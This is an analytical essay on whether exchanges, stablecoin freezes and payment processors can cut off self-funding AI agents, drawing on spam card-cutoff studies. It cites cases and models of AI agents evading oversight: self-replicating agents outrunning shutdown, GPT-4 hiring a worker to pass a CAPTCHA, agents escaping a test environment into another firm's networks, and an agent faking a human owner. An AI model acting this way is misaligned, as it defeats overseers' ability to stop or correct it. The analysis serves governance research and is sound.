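# Cryptocurrency exchanges and the control of payments by autonomous AI agents

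## How money reaches a cryptocurrency wallet and pays for computing

A cryptocurrency exchange is a business that swaps cryptocurrency for other cryptocurrency or for fiat money (state-issued money, such as dollars or euros). Most exchanges also hold their customers' funds, and anti-money-laundering laws already require many exchanges to monitor their customers. Some writers on AI governance now think exchanges could also monitor or cut off payments by AI agents that run without human supervision.

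An autonomous agent is an AI system that plans and acts through software tools with little or no human approval of each step. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual construction as a large language model that calls scripts, web services and other programs in pursuit of a goal. The program that makes these calls is small, but the model's size separates agents from older self-copying software. A computer worm can be a few kilobytes long and run unnoticed on an ordinary PC, whose owner pays for the electricity. The model behind a capable agent can take up hundreds of gigabytes and needs specialised chips, so someone has to rent those chips or pay a company for each request to a model it runs.

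Runpod, a US company that rents out chips, charges customers by the second against credit they buy in advance and stops their machines when the balance reaches zero, according to its *Billing overview*. The data on a stopped machine is permanently lost unless the customer has attached separate network storage. In May 2026, xpay, which keeps an index of services that agents can buy, recorded a Runpod price of $2.99 an hour for one Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip. At that price, $100 lasts about 33 hours, and a month of continuous running costs roughly $2,150. A model that needs eight such chips would use up the $100 in a little over four hours.

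A self-funding agent pays for its computing out of its own income. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (Denton, 2025), a post on a blog for Bank of England staff, considers whether anyone could cut such an agent off. Denton grants that an agent could hold cryptocurrency and pay under a pseudonym, but argues that the "on-ramps" and "off-ramps", the services that turn fiat money into cryptocurrency and back again, would still give regulators some control over it. On this view, exchanges and other ramps remain a chokepoint for a self-funding agent, meaning a small set of intermediaries that most payments of a given kind must pass through and that can refuse them.

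### Paying by card

Card payments are the standard example of a system in which many parties can refuse a payment. *Credit Card Swipe Fees and Routing Restrictions* (2024), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, lists five of them: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network (such as Visa or Mastercard), the merchant, and the merchant's bank, called the acquiring bank. Merchants often also hire a payment processor to run the checkout page and relay messages.

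When a buyer types a card number into a website, the processor sends the details to the acquiring bank and on to the network, which routes the request to the issuing bank to approve or decline. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013), which reports on a briefing by Mastercard officials, lists the automated tests of whether the card is valid, the account is open and in good standing, and the account has enough buying power. Companies along the route add their own fraud checks. Mastercard put its average network response time at 130 milliseconds. The money moves later, usually within one to three business days.

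Merchants also need a bank's permission to accept cards. Mastercard does not sign contracts with merchants, so an acquiring bank must sponsor each one, either directly or through a chain of agents, and must follow the network's rules. A merchant that no acquiring bank will sponsor cannot accept Mastercard. It has few other networks to turn to, because Visa, Mastercard, American Express and Discover process the vast majority of US credit card payments. American Express and Discover each act as network, issuing bank and acquiring bank.

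A completed card payment can also be reversed through a chargeback. If a customer disputes a charge and the issuing bank finds the merchant at fault, the issuing bank takes the money back from the acquiring bank, which charges the merchant. Merchants typically pay 1% to 3% of each sale to accept cards. At 3%, a merchant receives $97 from a $100 purchase.

### Paying on a blockchain

*Bitcoin* (Nakamoto, 2008) proposed a way for one party to pay another online without a financial institution in between. A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. Banks prevent this double-spending by keeping everyone's balance themselves. Bitcoin instead uses a network of computers that timestamp every payment into one shared chain of records. Nakamoto is a pseudonym whose owner remains unknown.

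*Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019), from the US standards agency NIST, describes blockchains as digital ledgers that usually have no central authority and in which, under normal operation, nobody can change a transaction once the network has published it. Anyone can read the whole ledger on Bitcoin and most other large blockchains.

People use cryptocurrency through a wallet, which NIST (2026) defines as software or hardware that stores private keys and derives addresses. A private key is a long random code. The wallet software uses it to compute a public key, then uses the public key to compute an address, which works roughly like an account number. To make a payment, the software writes a message that transfers a sum from one address to another, signs it with the private key, and sends it to the network. Computers on the network check the signature with the public key, confirm that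 the sending address has the funds, and add the payment to the ledger. The sender also pays the network a small fee.

Allen and colleagues count the ability to open accounts and move funds without registration or identification among the defining features of cryptocurrency, along with irreversibility. They describe owning a bitcoin as only being the recipient address in a correctly signed message on the Bitcoin blockchain, so there is no account for a company to close. The operators who add payments to the ledger could in theory leave one out, but the next operator can still add it, and blocking a payment for long would require many operators to act together.

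### Who holds the key

*Crypto Asset Custody Basics for Retail Investors*, by staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), compares the private key to a password and the public key to an email address. Unlike a password, a private key cannot be reset, so an owner who loses it loses the money. Anyone who obtains a copy of the key can spend the money.

Whoever holds a wallet's key controls the wallet. In a self-custody wallet, which regulators often call an "unhosted wallet", only the user holds the key. With third-party custody, an exchange or similar company holds the keys and the customer has a login. This is much closer to a bank account, because the company has identified the customer and can refuse a withdrawal. If the company fails, the customer may lose everything.

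A private key is a string of characters, and software can store one as easily as a person can. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026), a review from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, describes the typical autonomous agent on a blockchain as controlling its own wallet, though most deployments have preset limits on spending and permitted actions. A developer who deploys such an agent may well keep a copy of the key, in which case both the developer and the agent can control the wallet.

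### Stablecoins and ramps

Bitcoin's dollar price changes from hour to hour, which makes it inconvenient for paying bills set in dollars. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. Most are issued by a company that takes in dollars, creates ("mints") the same number of tokens, holds the dollars or government bonds in reserve, and promises to buy the tokens back at face value. Stablecoins were worth $316 billion in October 2025, according to the *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026) by FATF, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Fiat-backed tokens made up 95% of that value, and nearly all of them track the dollar. A few designs instead use other cryptocurrency as collateral or an algorithm that adjusts supply, and some of these have no central issuer.

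Wu finds that agents on blockchains mostly pay in stablecoins, particularly USDC, a dollar token from the company Circle, because they need predictable prices.

Unlike bitcoin, a stablecoin has an issuer, which can usually program the token so that it can stop a given address from moving its tokens. This is called an issuer freeze. The issuer can see every address that holds its tokens but knows who only a few of the holders are. FATF divides holders into two groups. Primary customers, mostly exchanges and institutions, buy from the issuer and undergo identity checks, while secondary holders get their tokens from someone else. A secondary holder with a self-custody wallet may never have undergone an identity check. That holder usually cannot redeem tokens with the issuer and has to sell them to get dollars.

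Exchanges are the best-known ramps between bank money and cryptocurrency. Other ramps include brokers who trade directly with customers, cryptocurrency cash machines, and websites that match individual buyers and sellers. "Decentralised exchanges", programs on a blockchain that swap one token for another, are not ramps because they do not pay out bank money. Financial regulation has mostly focused on the ramps. Allen and colleagues trace this in the United States to 2013 guidance from the Treasury's financial crimes unit, which treated businesses that exchange virtual currency as money transmitters, but not ordinary users.

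### One purchase by two routes

To buy $100 of Runpod credit with a bank card, a buyer opens a Runpod account, chooses the amount and enters the card details. The payment processor Stripe handles the checkout and says Runpod also relies on it for fraud prevention. The request then goes to the bank that issued the card, which has known the cardholder's name since it opened their bank account. If Stripe and the bank both approve the payment, the credit appears in the buyer's Runpod account.

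The same buyer could also open an account at an exchange, pass its identity check, send it $100 from a bank and, after small fees, buy stablecoins with the rest. The buyer could then withdraw the tokens to a self-custody wallet and pay the seller from it. Runpod accepts cryptocurrency through outside payment processors, and customers must complete any required identity verification before their first such payment.

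Cloudflare's *Stablecoin payments* describes how customers pay the internet infrastructure company for its services, some of which are computing. The customer picks "Crypto" at checkout, connects a wallet on a page that Stripe hosts, and signs a permit for the charge. The subscription starts once the blockchain confirms the payment, typically within seconds. If screening flags the wallet before confirmation, the payment fails. Confirmed payments can't be charged back, but Cloudflare can send a refund to the same wallet.

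| Route | Party | Does it learn who the buyer is? | Can it stop the payment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card | Issuing bank | Yes | Yes, by declining |
| Card | Card network | Sees card data, keeps no customer account | Yes, through its rules and controls |
| Card | Processor and acquiring bank | See the card details and what the checkout form asks for | Yes, by refusing the charge or dropping the seller |
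| Card | Seller of computing | Has an account email and perhaps a billing name | Yes |
| Exchange and wallet | Buyer's bank | Yes | Yes, by refusing the transfer to the exchange |
| Exchange and wallet | Exchange | Yes | Yes, until the tokens leave |
| Exchange and wallet | Stablecoin issuer | Usually not, sees only addresses | Yes, by a freeze |
| Exchange and wallet | Operators of the blockchain | No | Not singly |
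| Exchange and wallet | Seller's payment processor | Only if it checks identity | Yes, by rejecting the wallet |
| Exchange and wallet | Seller of computing | Has an account email, perhaps more | Yes |

A buyer who starts with money in a bank must get past more gatekeepers to pay with cryptocurrency than to pay by card. However, the card's issuing bank approves or declines every purchase, while the exchange decides only whether to release the tokens to the wallet and has no control over what the wallet pays for afterwards. A buyer whose wallet already holds stablecoins, perhaps because a customer paid in them, needs neither the bank nor the exchange.

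On both routes, prepayment delays the effect of blocking a payment. An agent renting one H100 with $100 of credit would keep running for 33 hours after somebody blocked its next payment, unless the seller intervened.

### Hubs, and four places to look

Denton argues for control through the ramps partly because of how financial networks are structured. In many networks, most members have only a few links while a handful of hubs have a great many, so most routes between two ordinary members run through a hub. Removing members at random then does little damage, but removing the hubs can split the rest into disconnected fragments. Denton expects exchanges and stablecoin issuers to become hubs even in systems built to avoid them. He borrows two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman for the powers a hub has. The "panopticon" effect is the power to observe, and the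 "chokepoint" effect is the power to block.

Whether either power reaches a self-funding agent depends on four steps: getting money, holding it, converting it and spending it.

Dollar payments are easy to control because they go into an account whose owner has been identified by a bank or payment company, whereas an agent that sells a service for stablecoins needs only an address to receive payment.

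An exchange can lock a wallet it holds, but not a self-custody wallet. The main remaining way to block money in a self-custody wallet is for the currency's issuer to freeze it, and bitcoin has no issuer. Wu cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that promotes Bitcoin, which put 9,000 monetary scenarios to 36 language models. The models chose stablecoins for payments 53% of the time and bitcoin as a long-term store of value 79% of the time. The questions were hypothetical and no money was at stake, but an agent that acted on these answers would keep its savings in bitcoin, which no issuer could freeze.

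Ramps convert between fiat money and cryptocurrency, and the claim is strongest when an agent can't avoid converting because its income or its bills are in fiat money. If both are in cryptocurrency, the agent doesn't need a ramp. The seller of computing probably still does, since power companies and chip makers want dollars, but then the seller is the exchange's customer and the one its identity check identifies. FATF knows of cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods with stablecoins and never cashed out, and it describes the data on how widely people buy ordinary goods this way as limited.

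A seller of computing that requires customers to identify themselves could stop an anonymous agent from spending its money there, even if that money had never passed through an exchange. The seller would then be the chokepoint, and the claim about exchanges would still be wrong.

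## Theoretical arguments for and against a payment chokepoint

Denton extends an argument already used in AI policy for computer chips. Governments can regulate the training of the largest models through computing power because they can measure it, detect it and deny access to it, and because only a few companies make the chips. This control weakens once a model exists, since better prompts or new tools can make the model far more capable with little extra computing. Denton therefore wants a control that works after release. He proposes financial access, which has the same four properties: payments can be counted, they leave records, institutions can refuse them, and most pass through a few institutions.

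The argument also requires money to make a real difference to what an agent can do, and Denton thinks it would. An agent with money could buy computing power to copy itself, pay for advertising that changes how people see AI, or hire people for tasks it can't do. He gives the example of GPT-4, an OpenAI model that in 2023 hired a worker through the website Taskrabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. If agents come to rely on companies such as Visa and Stripe, withdrawing access to their services would work as a "de facto 'kill switch'".

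Denton suggests separate financial rules for people and for agents, with five possible controls:

- mandatory registration of wallets that agents control
- tighter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach payment services
- limits on the purpose, number or value of an agent's payments
- systems that flag unusual payments and pass them to someone for review
- powers, prepared in advance, to cut agents off in high-risk situations

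He calls the approach "reversible unhobbling", where "unhobbling" means improving a finished model, for instance by giving it tools. A regulator could relax these controls if fears about agents proved overstated.

This scheme would work poorly for an agent without a sponsor, because nobody would register its wallet, and an exchange can apply an agent's spending limit only to an account it knows an agent controls. Allen and colleagues describe a similar gap in the law. US authorities look for the operator of a financial service, and it is unclear whom they could act against if no human directs an agent's transactions. Flagging and cutting off accounts seem more promising, because an exchange can do both without knowing who or what controls them.

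Denton's case for the ramps as a chokepoint depends on most hiring and procurement still running through regulated finance. He claims this only of the present, and it would stop being true if enough sellers accepted tokens. He doesn't expect the ramps, or the hubs he thinks will form around cryptocurrency, to give complete control. In his view, enforcement only has to make unwanted behaviour difficult enough.

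### Hubs and the states that control them

Denton's idea that hubs will form comes from *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which explains why networks that nobody planned to centralise end up with hubs. New members tend to connect to members that already have many connections. A service also becomes more useful as more people join it, and members are worse off if they leave while others stay. The paper's main example is SWIFT, the system that banks use to send each other payment instructions. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977, and by 2016 it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. The banks that founded it wanted something faster and safer than telegrams and did not plan to create a tool of foreign policy.

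A hub gives a state power only if the state has jurisdiction over it and has laws and agencies that can use it. The United States and its allies had both for SWIFT, so they could observe payments and cut banks off. On the internet, the United States could collect data from the companies at the centre, but it had no institution that could order them to shut others out. By the same reasoning, an exchange in a country that barely supervises it may be an important hub without giving any government much control.

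Farrell and Newman also describe limits to the theory. The oil market has so many buyers and sellers that it has no single point of control. Users stay with a hub only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, so a state that uses its power too often gives others a reason to build alternatives. They mention Russia's reported interest in a blockchain payment system for itself and its neighbours and write that such a ledger "could mute chokepoint strategies", though blockchains also carry risks for the governments that adopt them.

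Their theory is about countries, and an agent's payments are much smaller. A country that loses access to SWIFT has to find another way to settle its foreign trade, and few institutions are large enough to handle those payments. An agent that costs $1 an hour to run has to spend $720 a month, and one willing seller of computing may be enough. I therefore expect the number of willing sellers to matter more to the agent than the number of exchanges.

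### Why ramps may be too weak

Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, which first appeared in 2025, agree with Denton that control is possible at the ramps and custodial wallets. They think this control is too weak, for three reasons. Some exchanges check their customers poorly or operate in countries that don't require checks. Some sellers accept stablecoins, so a buyer may never need to convert. And mixers, which pool many users' cryptocurrency, make it hard to see where money came from. If an agent learned to avoid the controls, or was told to, Marino and Juels think the resulting harm might be impossible to prevent.

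Only the second reason removes the ramp. The other two make it less reliable, and Marino and Juels don't estimate by how much. They also overstate the case when they write that blockchain accounts can never be frozen, since they note elsewhere that the issuers of USDC and Tether, two major stablecoins, can freeze tokens. Their statement is true of bitcoin but not of the tokens that agents mostly use. They accept, in a closing discussion of opposing views, that ramps can undermine both a user's pseudonymity and the freedom from outside control.

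I find their argument about harm done without using an exchange more convincing. They imagine an agent told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings. The agent writes a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and can hold and pay out funds by itself. Victims pay in tokens, and the contract can keep attracting them after the agent is shut down. An exchange might stop the agent from turning its profits into dollars, but the victims would still have lost their money.

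Marino and Juels therefore want many of the safeguards in place before an agent gets a wallet. They suggest testing agents for harmful behaviour, limiting their spending, and requiring a second party to sign their payments. However, some of their other proposals rely on the same companies as Denton's. Exchanges would watch for payment patterns typical of software, and stablecoin issuers could demand evidence of human approval, such as a biometric check, before allowing an unusual payment.

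### Staying funded and outrunning shutdowns

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, ask what an agent would need in order to survive without a sponsor. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains itself by acquiring and spending its own resources, with no ongoing human participation. They describe four levels on the way there. At the first, a human sponsor pays the bills and can end the agent by switching it off. An agent reaches the second level when it controls its own funds and meets this condition:

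E[R] ≥ C_op

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a month. C_op is its operating cost over the same period, which is the total spent on running the model, outside tools, rented computers and storage, cryptocurrency transaction fees, and failures and retries. Money lost in converting cryptocurrency into dollars is not listed separately.

An agent at this level can pay for itself but is still easy to stop. It runs on one host, and if the host shuts the machine down, the money in the wallet doesn't help. At the third level the agent can start copies of itself on other hosts, so a shutdown ends one copy and leaves the others running. The copies persist as a group when:

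λ_spawn > λ_takedown

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies appear and λ_takedown is the rate at which others shut them down. Suppose each copy starts another every 10 days on average and lasts an average of 20 days. The number of copies then grows by about 5% a day and doubles in two weeks. If stricter checks by hosts raised the average time to start a copy to 25 days, the number would instead halve about every ten weeks. Both rates are averages, so chance matters while there are few copies. In the standard model with constant rates, a population that starts from a single copy still has a one-in-two chance of dying out when the spawn rate is twice the takedown rate.

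At the fourth level the agent also rewrites its own strategies and tools as conditions change. Qu and colleagues argue that central control by cloud providers, platforms or governments "affects prevalence, not existence", so it could make such agents rarer but not prevent them altogether. An agent can spread its copies over several providers and countries and hold its money without a bank. It doesn't need to be profitable all the time or at every kind of work, since one narrow line of business may be enough.

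This conflicts with Denton less than it first seems to. Denton asks only for friction, which would reduce the number of agents. The disagreement is about whether that reduction is enough. Qu and colleagues think even rare agents could do serious damage, and cite early malware and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). I think the answer depends on the harm. Cutting the number of agents by 90% would remove most of the problem if the worry is spam or pressure on freelancers' wages, but it would be much less reassuring if a single agent could do something catastrophic.

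Qu and colleagues also suggest that the law should allow an agent's funds to be frozen or seized, and that fully automated participants should face extra economic friction. But they argue that the agent is durable partly because nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the level of the blockchain. Any freeze would therefore have to come from a token's issuer or a custodian.

### What a wallet adds

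Many agents with wallets are much less independent than this. Allen and colleagues list the belief that a wallet makes an agent autonomous among the common misconceptions about AI and cryptocurrency. They distinguish two kinds of autonomy. "Intelligence autonomy" means acting on perception, learning and experience instead of fixed rules. "Execution autonomy" means resistance to tampering, censorship and shutdown. A wallet provides automation rather than either kind of autonomy. It lets an agent pay without a human approving each payment, which conventional payment companies can offer too, but whoever administers the server can still turn the agent off.

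So for most agents, a payment block is a roundabout way to do what an operator could do directly. In the newsletter Hyperdimensional (2026), AI policy writer Dean Ball describes how OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test environment and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's approval. The models ran on OpenAI's computers the whole time, so OpenAI could have stopped them by cutting the power. Payment controls become important when an agent rents its own machines and nobody knows which ones. If one wallet pays for all the machines, freezing it could stop every copy of the agent once the prepaid credit runs out, but this would do much less against copies with separate wallets.

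Running out of money may also not stop an agent permanently. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, argue that an agent on a blockchain can't die and can only go bankrupt. It stops when its wallet can't pay for the next transaction, and anyone can revive it by adding money to the wallet, even decades later. This applies to an agent whose program and memory are in permanent storage. On an ordinary rented machine, such as one from Runpod, the data may be lost when the balance runs out.

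### Identifying agents instead of banning them

Ball thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable, whatever governments do. He argues that the cost of computing is the only limit on their spread that is built into the technology, and that people will have to create most of the others.

He still opposes a complete ban because it would shut harmless agents out of legal work along with dangerous ones, and agents that can't earn money legally would have more reason to turn to crime. He compares this to the War on Drugs, which he thinks made many of the drug trade's problems worse.

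Instead, Ball wants every agent to have a persistent identifier, much as an American keeps one Social Security number for life. If an agent acts for a person, the businesses it deals with could trace it to that person. If an agent with no human behind it committed crimes, it would be blacklisted, lose access to the legal economy and have its assets frozen, while law-abiding agents could keep trading. People could still speak anonymously online, but they couldn't anonymously rent large amounts of computing from a company like Amazon Web Services. Ball hasn't settled whether the identifier should belong to each agent or to a whole family of models. If it belonged to a family, crimes by some copies could get every self-sovereign copy of that model blacklisted.

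The plan gives agents something to lose only if legal work pays reasonably well. Ball himself expects competition between agents to push the price of online gig work down to around what it costs to run them, and he expects crime to pay better at least some of the time. An agent that earns $730 a month legally and spends $720 on computing has little to lose if it is cut off from legal work.

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) raise a more basic problem with treating agents like people who have reputations. An identifier is attached to a wallet address, an account or a registered name, but the agent's behaviour comes from its model, instructions, tools and memory, and an operator can replace any of these while keeping the name. New identities also cost almost nothing. Hu and colleagues cite Friedman and Resnick (2001), who showed that when people can freely take new names,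 a community can do no better than to make all newcomers pay some kind of dues. Hu and colleagues accept that large deposits could make new identities expensive for agents, but point out that agents would then be constrained by economic regulation rather than reputation.

I think this objection weakens the blacklist more than the rest of Ball's plan. A cloud company can turn away customers who won't identify themselves, and a stablecoin issuer can freeze tokens, whether or not the agent has a stable character or cares about its reputation. A deposit would also slow copying and so lower λ_spawn. If each new identity required a $720 deposit, an agent that costs $720 a month would need twice as much money to start a copy with its first month paid.

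Any such plan also has to establish that the human named as an agent's owner is real. Hu and Fangting explore this with an imaginary technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and an heir. They alternate between improving the rule and attacking it. In the last round, an agent supplies a fake owner who passes every check, then becomes its own owner by inheritance. They expect control to move to the edges of the blockchain, where stablecoin issuers can freeze funds and other services can refuse to deal with the agent. Their thought experiment can't show how often such fraud would succeed.

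### An illustrative break-even calculation

A hypothetical agent that earns only cryptocurrency shows how much a ramp could matter. It costs $1 an hour to run, or $720 for a 720-hour month. The numbers are illustrative, although $1 an hour is close to the running cost that Qu and colleagues cite for MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese model. When the agent converts its earnings into dollars, it loses 5% in fees, and exchanges freeze 20% of what remains. Each dollar's worth of cryptocurrency then buys $0.95 × 0.80 = $0.76 of computing.

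If the agent has to convert everything it spends, it needs $720 ÷ 0.76, or about $947 a month. If it can pay half its bills directly in cryptocurrency, it needs $360 for those and $474 for the rest, or about $834 in total. If it can pay all of them directly, it needs $720. The table also includes cases in which exchanges freeze 50% or 90% of the money.

| Share of bills paid directly | Needed if exchanges freeze 20% | Needed if exchanges freeze 50% | Needed if exchanges freeze 90% |
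| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $947 | $1,516 | $7,579 |
| Half | $834 | $1,118 | $4,149 |
| Nine-tenths | $743 | $800 | $1,406 |
| All | $720 | $720 | $720 |

Freezing 90% of conversions would probably shut down an agent that had to convert everything. An agent that could pay nine-tenths of its bills directly would need to earn about twice its running cost, which is difficult but might be possible. Stricter exchanges make no difference in the bottom row.

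These averages understate a ramp's power. Suppose the 20% loss comes from exchanges completely freezing one monthly conversion in five. An agent with no savings would have to stop at the first freeze, so it would have about a 26% chance of lasting six months and a 7% chance of lasting a year. The exchange might also close the account after the first freeze, which would make things worse for the agent.

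The ramp can also slow copying even when it doesn't threaten an agent's survival. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month and must save one month's running costs to start a copy. If it has to convert everything, it has $53 left each month and needs 18 months to save $947. If it pays for everything directly, it has $280 left and needs less than three months to save $720. Both agents earn enough to cover their running costs (E[R] ≥ C_op). But if hosts shut each copy down after six months on average, only the agent that pays directly can start copies faster than they are shut down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). In this example, the ramp makes agents less common without stopping the first one from paying its bills, which is consistent with Qu and colleagues' phrase about prevalence.

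### When the seller needs the ramp

In the bottom row of the table, the agent no longer needs an exchange, but the seller does, because it has to turn the agent's tokens into dollars to pay for power and chips. Even if the seller raised its price to cover the same 5% fee, the agent would pay about $758 a month, compared with $947 if it had to convert everything itself. The $189 difference comes from frozen funds. The seller would probably lose much less to freezes, since it is an identified business with an ordinary reason to receive payments.

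The exchange finds it harder to control the agent. If the seller has 1,000 customers who each pay $720 a month, it brings the exchange $720,000 a month, and 0.1% of that comes from the agent. The exchange could refuse the seller's business, but this would also hurt the other 999 customers. It could instead keep the seller as a customer only if the seller identifies the people and companies it serves. Farrell and Newman describe how the United States uses its correspondent banks, which handle dollar payments for foreign banks, in a broadly similar way to control businesses beyond its direct reach.

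Denton would then still be right that a ramp gives regulators leverage, but the seller would have to carry out the check. If the seller doesn't ask who its customers are, the exchange may be able to trace the tokens to the agent's address, but it can't tell from the address whether a person or a program holds the key. The arrangement could also fail if the seller found an exchange that didn't require the check, or if it paid some of its own suppliers in tokens, because those suppliers would then need the ramp and would know even less about the agent. We can't work out from theory which sellers accept cryptocurrency or how much agents earn and pay.

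## Purchase studies and case histories of card cut-offs

Card networks were cutting off merchants long before anyone proposed cutting off AI agents, and researchers have measured some of the results. The best measurements come from studies of email spam. Around 2010, much spam advertised drugs, replica luxury watches and pirated software, and the sellers took Visa cards like any other online shop.

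### Finding the banks behind spam

In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the spam trade from the emailed link to the delivered parcel, looking for the step at which sellers had the fewest alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, and visited sites that accounted for 98% of them. Businesses called "affiliate programmes" handled the shops' products, payments and customer service, and paid spammers a commission for bringing in buyers. The team identified 45 programmes and shop brands across the three trades.

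The team then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. Of these, 76 were authorised and 56 settled. The card issuer shared its records, so the team could see which acquiring bank processed each shop's payments. Only 13 banks appeared in the records, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods. Azerigazbank, in Azerbaijan, accounted for over 60% alone.

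The 95% figure is partly an extrapolation. The team didn't buy from every shop, so they assumed that all shops in a programme used the same bank and weighted each programme by the amount of spam that advertised it. The assumption looks safe, since they found only two exceptions in their purchases.

Other parts of the business were much easier to replace. A new domain name could cost less than a dollar, and hosting that ignored complaints started at about $30 a month. Opening a merchant account directly with a bank took days or weeks, and Levchenko and colleagues couldn't find a middleman who would provide one in under five days. They kept ordering for four months after the main study. Many programmes still used the same bank, and most of those that had moved went to another bank already on the list. The only new bank to appear was Bank Standard, also in Azerbaijan, and three of the largest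 drug programmes moved to it.

The study suggested that US card-issuing banks refuse certain payments to banks on a list of those the sellers used. A modest number of test purchases could update the list faster than sellers could open new accounts. US card issuers had already done something similar with online gambling. The study showed that the sellers depended on a few banks, but it didn't test what would happen if those banks dropped them.

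### What happened after complaints

*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) studied the effects of brand owners' complaints to card networks. By late 2011, owners of drug and software brands were making their own test purchases and reporting the sellers to the networks. The network identified the acquiring bank and told it to deal with the merchant or face fines. Visa had also tightened its rules in June 2011, classing online drug sales as high-risk and requiring banks that took on new high-risk online merchants to have $100 million in equity capital.

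The study followed 25 drug programmes and 15 software programmes over two years. The researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints against merchant accounts. In all but a few cases, the account named in a complaint stopped appearing in their purchase records within 30 days.

To find out where the money went after each account stopped appearing, McCoy and colleagues checked which bank handled the next successful purchase from the same programme. The counts below combine their categories for old and new accounts at each bank.

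| Trade | Complaint about the account? | Accounts that stopped appearing | Next purchase at the same bank | Next purchase at another bank | No later purchase succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | No | 141 | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |
| Drugs | Yes | 32 | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |
| Software | No | 44 | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
| Software | Yes | 16 | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |

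Complaints clearly pushed programmes out of their banks, but in the drug trade the programmes mostly moved to other banks. The share of drug accounts with no later successful purchase was no higher after a complaint than without one. Software sellers did worse, although 16 accounts is a small sample. The last column can understate closures, because a programme that lost three accounts in turn and then closed would count as two moves and one stop. It can also overstate them, because some sellers had learned to spot test buyers and refuse their orders, which makes a working shop look closed.

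A seller could recover quickly from losing its bank accounts. In mid-November 2011 the drug programme PharmCash had an account at the State Bank of Mauritius and another at TBC Bank in Georgia. Brand owners complained about both, and PharmCash lost them within two months, which was unusually slow. It soon had a new account at each bank. After more complaints it lost those too, and moved to two banks in China.

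Moving to a new bank or processor was expensive. Those that accepted high-risk merchants might charge 10% or more of each sale, compared with under 2% for a low-risk shop, and commonly held back 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. If the period was 180 days, a programme with sales of $1 million a month would have $600,000 tied up, and could lose all of it if the bank closed its account over a complaint. McCoy and colleagues put the money at risk above $1 million in many cases. Finding a replacement could take weeks. Programmes with accounts at several banks could keep selling in the meantime, but they paid to maintain all of them.

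The software campaign worked better because one large software company targeted every programme that sold pirated copies of its products and went after each new account as it opened. Even banks that specialised in risky merchants had little reason to take these customers. In late November 2011, the programme OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in a Russian-language forum declared that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" and reported a week later that all such programmes had closed, although two had kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products and continuing to sell pirated copies of other software.

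Some programmes that lost their card accounts tried PayPal, bank transfers, Western Union and Bitcoin. The software sellers' attempts with PayPal and Bitcoin failed, according to every report McCoy and colleagues had seen. An earlier study of a large online pharmacy found that cards brought in over 95% of its revenue. Few people shopping for cheap pills in 2012 owned bitcoin, and a shop that accepted only bitcoin would probably have lost them to one that still took Visa.

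The same method would reveal less about an agent that sold its services for stablecoins. A test purchase would show the agent's wallet address, but the only company to complain to would be the stablecoin's issuer, since no acquiring bank would be involved. Test purchases might be more useful against sellers of computing. A few small orders paid in cryptocurrency could show which payment processors serve the sellers that ask for no identification, and whether those sellers depend on as few companies as the spam trade did.

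### Did card bans create criminal demand for cryptocurrency?

The spam sellers lost the ability to take card payments, tried Bitcoin and mostly failed. This makes them a poor example for the common account that criminals turned to Bitcoin because card companies shut them out. The two best-known early criminal uses of Bitcoin don't fit that account well either.

Silk Road, an online market for illegal drugs, opened in early 2011 and took Bitcoin from the start. It never took cards, so it can't be a case of displacement, in which activity moves to another route after one is closed. Bitcoin instead made a new kind of market practical. Card rules may still have influenced Silk Road's design, because anyone planning an anonymous drug market would know that a card network would refuse it or pass its records to the police.

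Ransomware, which locks a victim's computer or files until the victim pays, had a working payment system before Bitcoin. Some early versions required victims to send a premium-rate text message, which added the ransom to a phone bill. Later versions required prepaid vouchers, which anyone could buy for cash in a shop. The victim typed in the voucher's code, which the criminal could then spend or sell. CryptoLocker, which began spreading in September 2013, accepted both vouchers and Bitcoin.

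Voucher companies eventually made this harder. Green Dot, the US company behind MoneyPak vouchers, withdrew the version that worked by code in early 2015. By then an international police operation had already shut down CryptoLocker, in mid-2014, and the criminals behind newer ransomware such as CTB-Locker were demanding only bitcoin. The withdrawal came too late to explain why ransomware criminals adopted Bitcoin, though it would have discouraged a return to vouchers. The vouchers' drawbacks are a better explanation. They had value limits and were sold only in some countries, and the issuer could block a code before anyone spent it.

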